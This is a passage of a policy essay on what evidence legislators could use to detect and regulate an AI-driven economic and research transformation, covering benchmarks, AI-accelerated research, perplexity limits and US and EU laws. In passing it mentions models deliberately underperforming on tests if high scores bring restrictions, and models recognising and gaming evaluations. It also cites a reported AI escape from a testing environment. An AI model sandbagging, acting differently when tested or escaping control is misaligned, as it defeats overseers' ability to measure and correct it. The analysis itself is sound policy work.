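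Productivity has grown well since then, but this does not refute his forecast, which concerns total factor productivity, because some of the rise in output per hour comes from the investment boom. The data could not confirm his forecast either, because a gain of 0.07 points a year would, by the formula above, take about 800 years to detect.

Acemoglu's inputs are easier to criticise. They came from studies of what early generative AI could do, and today's models can do much more. Doubling all three numbers would raise the ten-year gain to 5.5%, or about half a point a year. The estimate also leaves out the possibility that AI speeds up science, which is central to most arguments that it will be transformative. His forecast now looks too low, mainly because AI has improved so much, but he may still prove right about how slowly firms turn a new ability into productivity.

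### Whether the data can arrive in time

Economic data can arrive in time to justify some policies on jobs and income. They are much less likely to justify restrictions on frontier AI in time, because ordinary productivity figures do not prove that AI is safe, as Kapoor and Narayanan accept.

The data would also be of limited help if growth became explosive. Growth of 30% a year would be easy to spot, since output would rise by almost 7% in the first quarter and statisticians would publish the figure about a month later. But if Congress then took two years to pass a law, the economy would be 69% larger by the time it passed, and the companies responsible would probably be far more powerful. Tests of what AI can do might give earlier warning. One such test, the Remote Labor Index, measures how much paid freelance work AI agents can complete.

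If the change is gradual, it takes longer to confirm, but less happens in the meantime. After the sixteen years needed to detect a half-point rise, the economy is only about 8% larger than it would have been. A government could reasonably wait for that evidence before concluding that AI had transformed the economy as a whole. It should not wait as long to help young people who cannot find a first job, since payroll data showed their difficulties within three years of ChatGPT's release. That evidence is strong enough to justify training schemes, better unemployment insurance and closer monitoring, all of which would be useful even if AI were only part of the cause.

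Some economists want to prepare before the figures are clearer. In July 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab announced that sixteen Nobel laureates had joined a call to prepare for AI's economic transformation. A month later, Brynjolfsson and his co-authors reported that they still saw no widespread job losses. The two positions are consistent, because a change only has to be reasonably likely to be worth preparing for.

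Legislators could also pass a law now that takes effect later, such as one that taxes AI companies and pays displaced workers once labour's share of income falls below a set level. They would have to choose the level carefully. A law drafted in 2019 to take effect when labour's share reached a record low could already be in force, and economists would still be arguing about whether AI was responsible. The cause may not matter much for a tax that compensates workers, but it would matter a great deal for a ban on developing more capable models.

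## What AI capabilities and AI-run research would show

Tests of AI models can give earlier warning than economic data, because testers can learn what a model can do before anyone uses it at work. A company might find in March that its new agent handles insurance claims as well as a clerk, release it in May and spend the next few years selling it to insurers. The effect might not appear in national productivity figures for a decade.

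But the test shows only that the agent can do the work. Whether clerks lose their jobs also depends on the agent's price, the law, and how many mistakes insurers will tolerate. Test scores give better early warning of misuse than of job losses because, as Kapoor and Narayanan pointed out, criminals can use a new model immediately.

### How long a task AI can complete

METR's best-known measure is the "time horizon", the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability. METR estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, has the model attempt it, and fits a curve to the results. The hours are the person's, and the model itself may need only minutes. A simple version of the curve is

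*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where *P* is the chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer.

If *h* is eight hours and β is 1, the model has an 80% chance of completing a two-hour task but reaches 99% only on tasks of about five minutes. An employer who cannot tolerate mistakes would still have to check most of its work. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the 80% horizon is more useful than the 50% one for deciding how much work to hand over without review.

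METR's tasks mostly involve software, where success is easy to define and an agent can check its own work. Few jobs are like that. Long tasks are also expensive to include, because timing a month-long task means paying someone for a month. In January 2026 METR increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but if a model completes half of them, the standard error of its success rate is still about nine percentage points. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warned in November that the abilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure. If a law set its threshold in hours of task length, regulators could therefore run out of good tests just when they needed them.

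*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares models' time horizons on benchmarks with their time horizons on work inside AI companies. At 80% reliability, the horizons Naam estimated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as the one in OpenAI's data on its researchers' tasks, and 41 times as long as the one in Google's data. The exact ratios mean little, because the benchmark horizons are estimates and the companies' tasks differ from METR's. But a gap this large is good evidence that a model able to do a day's work in a test may manage much less in an office.

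### Paid work and an employer's standard

Mazeika and colleagues' *Remote Labor Index* (2025) tests AI agents on real freelance projects that somebody has already paid for, and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in November 2026, while Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were at about 21%.

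A success rate of 41.3% may sound too low to matter, but it depends on what failure costs. Suppose a client would pay a freelancer $500. An AI attempt costs $10, and checking it costs $50. If the client tries AI first and hires the freelancer only when it fails, the average cost is

$60 + 0.587 × $500 ≈ $354.

The client saves about $146 per project. At a 2.5% success rate, the same approach would cost about $548, more than hiring the freelancer. The client saves money once the success rate passes 12%. If checking costs $250, however, the rate has to pass 52%, which even the best agent does not reach. The index is thus reasonable evidence that AI can take over work that is easy to check, and weaker evidence about work where mistakes are hard to see.

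In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 about 82%, even though the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks.

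These results are compatible with the Remote Labor Index. A model can have a high average score and still pass no tasks if it does most of each task well but leaves out something the employer needs. Such a model might save staff a lot of time without replacing any of them. Epoch is also one small and demanding organisation, so its standard may be stricter than most employers'.

Some of the failures matter especially for AI research. The models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts, and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, and a model that cannot recognise better work will be bad at deciding which experiments to pursue.

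### Anthropic's acceleration

AI's role in AI research is the most disputed sign and probably the most important, because recursive self-improvement could raise AI's abilities much faster than any trend in past test results would suggest. Fortune (2026) reported that some people hope this process would lead to a breakthrough in AI safety, while many safety experts fear that safety research would fall behind.

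In *When AI Builds Itself*, published in June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to its systems, up from a few percent before early 2025. Each engineer was shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as a few years before (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*). The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted that the accompanying call for a possible slowdown was genuine. Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public days before publishing the report.

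Eight times as much code does not mean eight times as much research, because AI may write longer programs for the same purpose, and people ask for programs they would not have bothered to write themselves when getting them takes little effort. In September, Anthropic said that AI "leads" more than a quarter of its research and development (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic*). That figure is closer to a measure of AI's role in research, but it depends on someone's judgment of what counts as leading.

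Surveys of AI companies' staff are not much more reliable. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a survey that Anthropic had used to argue that its models were not close to automating research. METR thought the survey provided little evidence because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of other evidence.

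METR then spent eleven weeks, from August to October, examining Anthropic's internal data on performance, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and it tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

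The main estimate came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous nineteen months, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If AI caused 80% of the increase, it raised the pace by a factor of about 1.7 by itself:

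1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7.

Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Progress can also speed up for reasons other than AI doing research. Epoch AI found that the best "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering, have improved by 14 points a year on its index since September 2024, compared with 6 points for other models. A new method invented by people can evidently more than double the pace too. METR's attribution of the faster pace to AI is therefore at least as important as its estimate of that pace, and is less certain.

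Outsiders cannot check the attribution properly. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence its evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding information that could help other developers go faster. This is a sensible reason, particularly for anyone who wants AI to slow down, but it leaves legislators relying on METR's judgment. Their position used to be worse, because details about the technology and its risks had come mainly from AI companies, as Chan and Huamani (2026) noted in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

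The redactions matter most near a threshold. In August, Anthropic publicly said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reported that the private version of the document described a factor above 2 as plausible, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the document's indicators. No existing measurement is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

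### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI reported on its own research in September and November. According to its *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August its agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work. The median researcher, ranked by AI use, used more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices. These figures measure effort, so an agent that spends a night on a useless experiment adds to them. Researchers were also running more experiments than at any time since January 2025, but OpenAI's computing power had grown considerably too.

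OpenAI's data on success are more informative. The company used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had completed researchers' requests, counting only requests with a clear outcome. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, a human had to intervene at least once. Planning what to work on made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote. OpenAI believed it had built an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks under direction, and it aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

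In its November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI compared spending on agents with labour costs, examined how researchers divided their time, and tracked code, experiments and its models' scores on a capability index. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed about 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of finished models. People are still needed for the kinds of tasks agents often fail, and an average of these figures would hide those failures.

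### Bottlenecks and feedback

The parts of a job that AI cannot speed up limit how fast the whole job can go. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI makes 60 days' worth of the work ten times faster. That work now takes six days, but the rest still takes 40. The project takes 46 days instead of 100, so it goes

1 / (0.4 + 0.6/10) ≈ 2.2

times faster. Even if AI did its share instantly, the project would go only 2.5 times faster.

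| Share of the work AI speeds up | Overall speed if AI is ten times faster | Overall speed if AI is instant |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.2 times | 2.5 times |
| 80% | 3.6 times | 5 times |
| 95% | 6.9 times | 20 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 100 times |

Impressive results on many separate tasks are thus consistent with a modest overall gain, as Narayanan would expect. But the largest gains come when the last bottlenecks disappear, so a modest gain today is weak evidence that the pace will stay modest. Some bottlenecks may last, since large experiments need computing power regardless of the designer's skill. Lorica reported that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

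Faster research doesn't guarantee an explosion in AI capabilities, because improvements may get harder to find. Suppose the first generation of models takes 12 months to develop, and each later one needs twice as much research as the one before. If each generation makes research 1.5 times faster, the second takes 16 months and the third about 21, so progress slows down even though AI is doing more of the work. If each generation instead makes research three times faster, the second takes eight months and the third just over five. An endless series of generations would then take only 36 months in total, although a shortage of chips or electricity would presumably interrupt it.

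A single doubling of speed, like the one METR estimated, fits either story. To tell them apart, evaluators would have to track the pace over several generations, and in the second story there might be little time to do so. An AI that designed, trained and tested a better successor with no human help would be much clearer evidence, but by then the process regulators wanted to prevent would already have started.

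Some legislators don't intend to wait for that. In *Policy can still work on short timelines*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) cited both acceleration reports when they described growing fears that recursive self-improvement was close. They noted that a revised FRONTIER Act would treat such self-improvement as a category of catastrophic risk.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reported that they suggested perplexity as the measure, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

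Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, before each word, assigns a probability to every word that could come next. (Models actually predict fragments of words, but the principle is the same.) If it gave the *n* words that really came next the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

If a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to three words, the product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A lower perplexity means better prediction.

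The measure is attractive to a regulator because a company can calculate it cheaply while still training a model, long before there is a product to test. It also keeps changing as models improve, whereas an exam stops being useful once every model gets full marks.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and that companies could easily game it. He also argued that a limit based on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards for success. Such training can make a model much better at hacking or research without making it any better at predicting text.

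The last objection seems the most serious, and OpenAI's September figures give it some support. When the company restricted work on its Astra model in August, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the affected research fell by 59% in a week. Work on other models expanded enough to offset about 85% of the fall. A limit on one kind of progress may mostly redirect effort to another, because researchers will find other uses for idle chips. Perplexity might still be useful alongside tests of what models can do, as long as no company could satisfy the rule with perplexity alone.

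A legal limit would also reverse the usual incentive to cheat on benchmarks. Companies now want high scores because these attract customers. If a high score triggered a delay or an inspection, a company would gain by making its model look worse, for example by training it to do badly on the kind of text the regulator used.

### The record of AI forecasts

Forecasts are the only sign that can come years in advance. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts and found that most people had expected too little progress. The public and "superforecasters" (people with excellent forecasting records on other subjects) were the furthest off. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

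Some of the errors were large. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they reached $100 billion in July. Todd, who was more bullish than most, predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, by the end of the year, but models had reached 94% by September.

This record gives legislators good reason not to feel safe just because most forecasters expect slow progress, but it is less clear that they should believe the boldest forecasts instead. Todd's examples concern revenue and test scores, which are easier to predict than effects on society, and Naam found that influential forecasts had greatly overestimated the length of real research tasks that AI could reliably do. The forecasts are also not independent. If AI improves faster than expected, hundreds of predictions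 will be wrong in the same direction for the same reason, so the record is closer to one observation than hundreds.

Company leaders made the most accurate forecasts, but they also have the most to gain from being believed. They may have done well because they see models before anyone else. Requiring them to give evaluators what they learn from this early access would make it easier to judge their forecasts on the evidence.

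Even a heavily discounted forecast can matter. Hashim and colleagues quoted the AI researcher Paul Christiano as giving about a one-third chance of superintelligence within a year on the current path. A legislator who thought that estimate was four times too high would still put the chance at about 8%. If superintelligence has not arrived by November 2027, that will not show that Christiano was wrong, since he thought it probably wouldn't.

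### Candidate signs of a transformation

The table includes the economic signs for comparison.

| Sign | What it would establish | How early it appears | Who holds the data | How people could game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizons and other benchmarks | AI can do well-defined tasks of a given difficulty | Before release, if testers have access | AI companies and testers | Train for the test, or underperform on purpose if a high score brings restrictions |
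| Remote Labor Index | AI can replace some freelance work | Around release | The index's makers and AI companies | Train on similar projects, or spend more on computing than a client would |
| Work graded by an employer | AI can meet one organisation's standard | Around release | The employer | Choose unusually easy or hard tasks |
| Faster AI research | AI is speeding up its own development | Before the resulting models are released | AI companies and any evaluators they admit | Count code instead of results, pick a convenient baseline, or redact the evidence |
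| A better model built with no human help | Recursive self-improvement is possible | Perhaps too late for a new law | AI companies | Keep a person to approve each step without really checking it |
| Perplexity | A model predicts text better | During training | AI companies | Shift effort to reinforcement learning, or make the model predict the test text badly |
| Forecasts | Informed people expect a large change | Possibly years ahead | Forecasters, though some rely on private data | Exaggerate to attract investors, or play down risks to avoid regulation |
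| Fewer jobs for young people in exposed occupations | AI may be reducing some people's opportunities | Within a few years of wide use | Payroll companies and statistical agencies | Blame AI for job cuts made for other reasons |
| Faster growth in productivity | The whole economy is changing | After years or decades, unless the change is very large | Statistical agencies | Hard to fake, but easy to credit to AI without proof |

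## How much evidence should be required, and what current laws require

Early signs of a coming transformation are not conclusive, so lawmakers have to decide how sure they must be before they act. In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have barred companies from releasing AI models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. He said that AI rules must rest on "empirical evidence and science". A year later he signed SB 53, which mostly makes companies publish their safety plans and report incidents. The evidence of danger had grown by then, but SB 53 also required much less of companies than SB 1047 would have.

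### The dispute over evidence-based policy

Seventeen researchers, including Rishi Bommasani, Fei-Fei Li and Arvind Narayanan, made the best-known call for evidence in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024). They wrote that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence for the risks it addresses should meet a high standard. They also called for research on marginal risk, the danger AI adds to what people could already do. If a model's advice on growing a pathogen is no better than a search engine's, a rule against the model would impose a burden without preventing any harm.

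Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that waiting for evidence can stop anyone from collecting it. They gave several reasons to think that the existing evidence understates AI's dangers:

- Companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users, and Microsoft fixed the problem without ever publishing a report on what had caused it.
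- Some effects are hard to measure. Developers can easily train a model not to insult an ethnic group, but subtler biases in how it describes people survive the training and are harder to detect.
- A good record can mislead. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before the launch that destroyed it.
- AI companies employ or fund much of the research community, and tobacco and oil companies used their influence over research to delay regulation for decades.

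These biases are real, but alarming results also attract attention, which creates a bias in the opposite direction. Tobacco is also an awkward precedent. By the mid-1960s the industry was disputing a great deal of evidence that smoking kills, whereas the evidence for the largest dangers of AI is still thin.

Casper and colleagues also pointed out that five of the seventeen researchers had industry ties that the article didn't list, including a vice-presidency at Meta. The omission deserved criticism, but it does not refute the argument that a costly rule needs good grounds.

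Casper and colleagues' most useful contribution is to distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, while a requirement to print nutrition labels is a process rule. They accept that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule. But they think it is a reason not to postpone a process rule, because the less people know, the more they need the information the rule would produce.

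They listed fifteen such rules, including registration of frontier models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, in February 2025 the European Union fully met nine of the fifteen, and the United States met one, because it had a government institute that studied AI safety.

Like Egan and colleagues, they note that companies have legal reasons not to look for dangers. They want the law to make every company keep records and to let courts compare the records, so that the careless company, not the candid one, looks bad.

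Opponents worry that process rules will lead to substantive ones. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the information disclosed persuaded policymakers, and that a democracy should not be protected from information about what it consumes. This answer is good if officials read the reports carefully, but weaker if a single frightening incident, taken out of context, pushes a legislature into passing a bad law. Process rules can also be more burdensome than the name suggests. For example, requiring a company to pass an outside assessment before release is effectively a substantive rule.

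The two sides are closer than their rhetoric suggests. Bommasani and his co-authors asked for a high standard of evidence only for highly committal policy. Like the other side, they favoured registries and incident reporting, though they didn't say what role regulators should play. The two sides disagree mainly about whether governments should compel companies to supply the evidence.

### What counts as evidence

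After the veto, Newsom asked three experts, including Li, to advise the state. Their work led to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), published that June. Bommasani was one of its two lead writers, so some of the people who had asked for a high standard of evidence had to specify what evidence would meet it.

They took a broad view of evidence, including observed harms, simulations, deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave, and comparisons with earlier technologies. They wrote that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do extensive harm.

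The nuclear comparison shows that a prediction can be evidence, but its strength depends on the theory behind it. Physicists could calculate the energy a bomb would release, but no one has a comparable theory for predicting how a society will change when an AI agent does most office work for less than a clerk's wage. Predictions about AI seem most reliable where testers can directly check part of the predicted chain of events, such as whether a model gives correct advice on growing a virus.

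Historical comparisons are easier to abuse because the writer chooses the cases. The California report used tobacco and oil to show why the public needs independent information, and in both cases the danger turned out to be real. A writer who chose technologies that people had feared needlessly would draw a different lesson. The report partly guarded against this by including pesticide regulation, building codes and seat belt rules as examples of rules that worked, and by saying that AI companies don't necessarily share tobacco companies' motives. Such comparisons are better at showing how a rule can succeed or fail than at showing how dangerous AI is.

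Bommasani and colleagues borrowed the idea of an "evidence dilemma", much like Collingridge's, from an international scientific report led by Yoshua Bengio. That report found clear evidence of harm from scams, bias, sexual images made without consent, and violations of privacy. It found growing but unclear evidence for the risks of large effects on jobs, help with biological attacks, and loss of control.

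The evidence can also grow quickly. The final version of the California report, from June 2025, included more evidence than the March draft that models could help novices with weapons and that they could often detect when someone was testing them. A legislature that took two years to pass a bill would be acting on evidence from models several generations old.

By design, the report does not cover AI's effects on work. Its advice therefore applies to specific dangers and gives lawmakers little help in deciding how much evidence to require before responding to a broad social upheaval.

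### Proof in proportion to the rule

Both sides could probably accept that the proof required should rise with a rule's cost and with the difficulty of undoing it. A short calculation shows why. Let *p* be the chance that a danger is real, *B* the net good the rule does if it is, and *C* what the rule costs if it isn't. The rule is worth adopting if

*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*,

that is, if *p* > *C*/(*B* + *C*).

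The figures below are invented.

| Rule | *B* | *C* | Chance of danger needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to report test results | $1 billion | $10 million | 1% |
| Approval before release, repealed after one year if the danger is not real | $40 billion | $5 billion | 11% |
| The same, but repeal takes five years | $40 billion | $25 billion | 38% |
| The five-year rule, against an irreversible disaster | $1,000 billion | $25 billion | 2.4% |

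The reporting duty does far less good than the approval rule, but it needs much weaker proof to justify it because it imposes so little burden. Slow repeal more than triples the proof needed to justify the approval rule, so an expiry date can make a strict rule easier to justify.

The last row shows how people can endorse the same principle and still vote differently on a bill. A rule needs less proof if the harm it targets is irreversible, and more if the rule itself is irreversible. People who fear extinction enter a huge number for *B* and conclude that a small chance is enough. Their opponents doubt that the rule would prevent the disaster, which makes *B* small again.

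The example also shows what Casper and colleagues mean by producing evidence. Suppose the chance of danger is 20%. The five-year approval rule needs 38%, so a sensible legislature rejects it. Now suppose that a reporting duty gives the legislature a test that catches 80% of real dangers and raises a false alarm for 10% of harmless technologies. Out of 100 such technologies, 20 are dangerous and 80 are not. The test flags 16 of the first group and 8 of the second. Two-thirds of the flagged ones are dangerous, which is enough to justify approval for those alone. The average gain is

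(16 × $40 billion − 8 × $25 billion)/100 = $4.4 billion

per technology, before subtracting the small cost of reporting. The reporting duty is valuable because the stricter rule isn't yet justified.

But the test has to be accurate. If it raised false alarms for 40% of harmless technologies, it would flag 16 dangerous ones and 32 harmless ones. Only a third of those flagged would be dangerous, which is still below 38%, so a flag would not change the legislature's decision. Reporting rules therefore need some control over the quality of the tests behind the reports.

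### If-then commitments

A legislature can also decide in advance what evidence it would act on. Karnofsky, for example, proposes that only models with a "tripwire capability" should need strong safeguards. People can agree to such if-then commitments even if they disagree about whether the capability will ever appear.

Companies have already had to act on commitments of this kind. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning line for cyberattacks, which is set below the level Google considers critical. In May 2025 Anthropic added stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without proof that the model was dangerous, because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Where a commitment places the burden of proof therefore depends on whether the duty applies when tests find an ability or when they fail to rule it out.

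A safety margin that is adequate when a company chooses it can become too small if AI speeds up research, even if the margin was meant to guard against that acceleration. Suppose new safeguards take eight months to build and the company tests its models every three months. A test might not detect that a model has passed the warning line until three months afterward, so the line has to be at least 11 months of progress, at the current pace, short of the dangerous level. If AI then doubles the speed of research, models cover that distance in five and a half months, and the safeguards arrive between two and a half and five and a half months too late.

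Tests can also miss the ability they are looking for. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in use.

Another problem is that SB 53 lets companies choose and change their own thresholds. Large developers must publish their thresholds and follow their published frameworks, but a developer whose next model is about to cross a threshold may change the framework, provided it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. The embarrassment of doing this publicly deters developers somewhat, but it is a much weaker constraint than a threshold set by a regulator.

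### Laws in force in Europe, California and New York

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, comes closest to treating AI's scale as a reason to regulate it. The Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It ties this risk to "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have "a significant impact on the Union market", either because the models reach many people or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or "society as a whole".

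A harm can therefore count before anyone has suffered it, and a model's reach can count on its own. Developers must evaluate these models, reduce their systemic risks, secure them and report serious incidents, but they do not need permission to release them. The Act thus regulates on very broad grounds but imposes fairly modest duties, which is close to the approach the calculation above supports.

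The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the additions and multiplications that computers perform. A developer may argue that its model is an exception, but it bears the burden of proof. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on criteria such as its number of users.

In practice, the Act is narrower than its definition suggests. The code of practice that accompanies it names four risks that developers must always examine: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Mass unemployment isn't among them. The duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

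California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, focuses on specific kinds of disaster. The statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model helps make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

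An AI agent that put a million clerks out of work would not meet this definition, because losing a job is neither an injury nor damage to property. A thousand separate cyberattacks that each did $10 million of damage would not meet it either, although the total would be $10 billion. California does not require proof that a catastrophe has happened, but the danger must be of a kind somebody has already described.

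The law's main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish a safety framework and usually have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. Penalties go up to $1 million per violation, which is a small amount for a company that earns billions.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and effective 1 January 2027, closely follows California's law but gives companies 72 hours to report an incident. The version the legislature first passed would also have barred the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated the removal of that provision, so New York, like California, considered a substantive rule but enacted a process rule. The Illinois legislature passed a frontier safety bill in 2026.

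### The executive order and Anthropic's models

The federal government took its strongest action so far without relying on an AI statute. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine leading models for up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it did not require a licence. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

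Export controls exist to protect national security and foreign policy, so the action rested on what particular models could do rather than on AI's general potential. They also let officials act fast, because American export law exempts such decisions from most public consultation rules and much court review. The restriction lasted only 19 days, and a short restriction needs less proof than a long one. But The Information reported that the administration was still refusing in November to release information on the testing framework, so companies cannot plan for the standard, and outsiders cannot tell what finding would lead the administration to block another model.

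A commentary from LawAI, the institute where Winter and Bullock work, concluded that the government needs an open, legally sound and democratically legitimate way to address the security risks of advanced AI. It described the main federal draft at the time as the best attempt yet, but said Congress should not pass it as written.

### Bills before Congress

That draft was the Great American AI Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released in June. It covered subjects from workforce training to international standards, but its rules for frontier models mattered most to many companies, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that it would also have overridden state laws for three years. Those laws could have included all three state measures on frontier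 developers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, with two other Republicans and two other Democrats. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the bill was referred to two House committees on 23 July. One sponsor, Representative Erin Houchin, said in a release from Trahan's office that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that same week.

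The July bill matched the strength of its measures to the proof behind them unusually carefully. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) describes these layers:

- Every developer of a frontier model would publish a report on each new model and notify the government of critical incidents. No evidence of danger would be necessary.
- Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending, both over three years, would also publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit.
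- The largest, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would have a licensed outside organisation continuously assess their safety measures.
- The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". A preliminary finding would support an order of 45 days. An order of 90 days would need a full written finding, and the Secretary would need a fresh one to renew it.

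The Secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing, and the developer could appeal to the courts. The bill would also make this process the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That might prevent a repeat of what happened in June, though officials could still try to rely on another ground, such as the export of sensitive technology.

The outside assessors in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would have applied an odder test, under which a developer has reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level if a model's expected benefits outweigh the remaining risk. If a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, a model with expected benefits of $50 billion could carry a risk of up to 5%, and one with benefits of $500 billion could carry a risk of up to 50%. On this test, AI's potential to transform society becomes a reason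 to tolerate more danger. In Jones's models, even infinite consumption often justifies a risk of only a few percent, which suggests that simply comparing dollars can go badly wrong when a catastrophe would kill many people.

The bill defines catastrophic risk almost exactly as California does, and its definition of property excludes falls in the value of shares. A stock-market crash caused by AI, however large, would therefore not count as catastrophic.

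On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised version, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. The revision adds recursive self-improvement to the categories of catastrophic risk. This would change the kind of evidence required, because regulators could act on self-improvement itself without knowing which harms it might cause.

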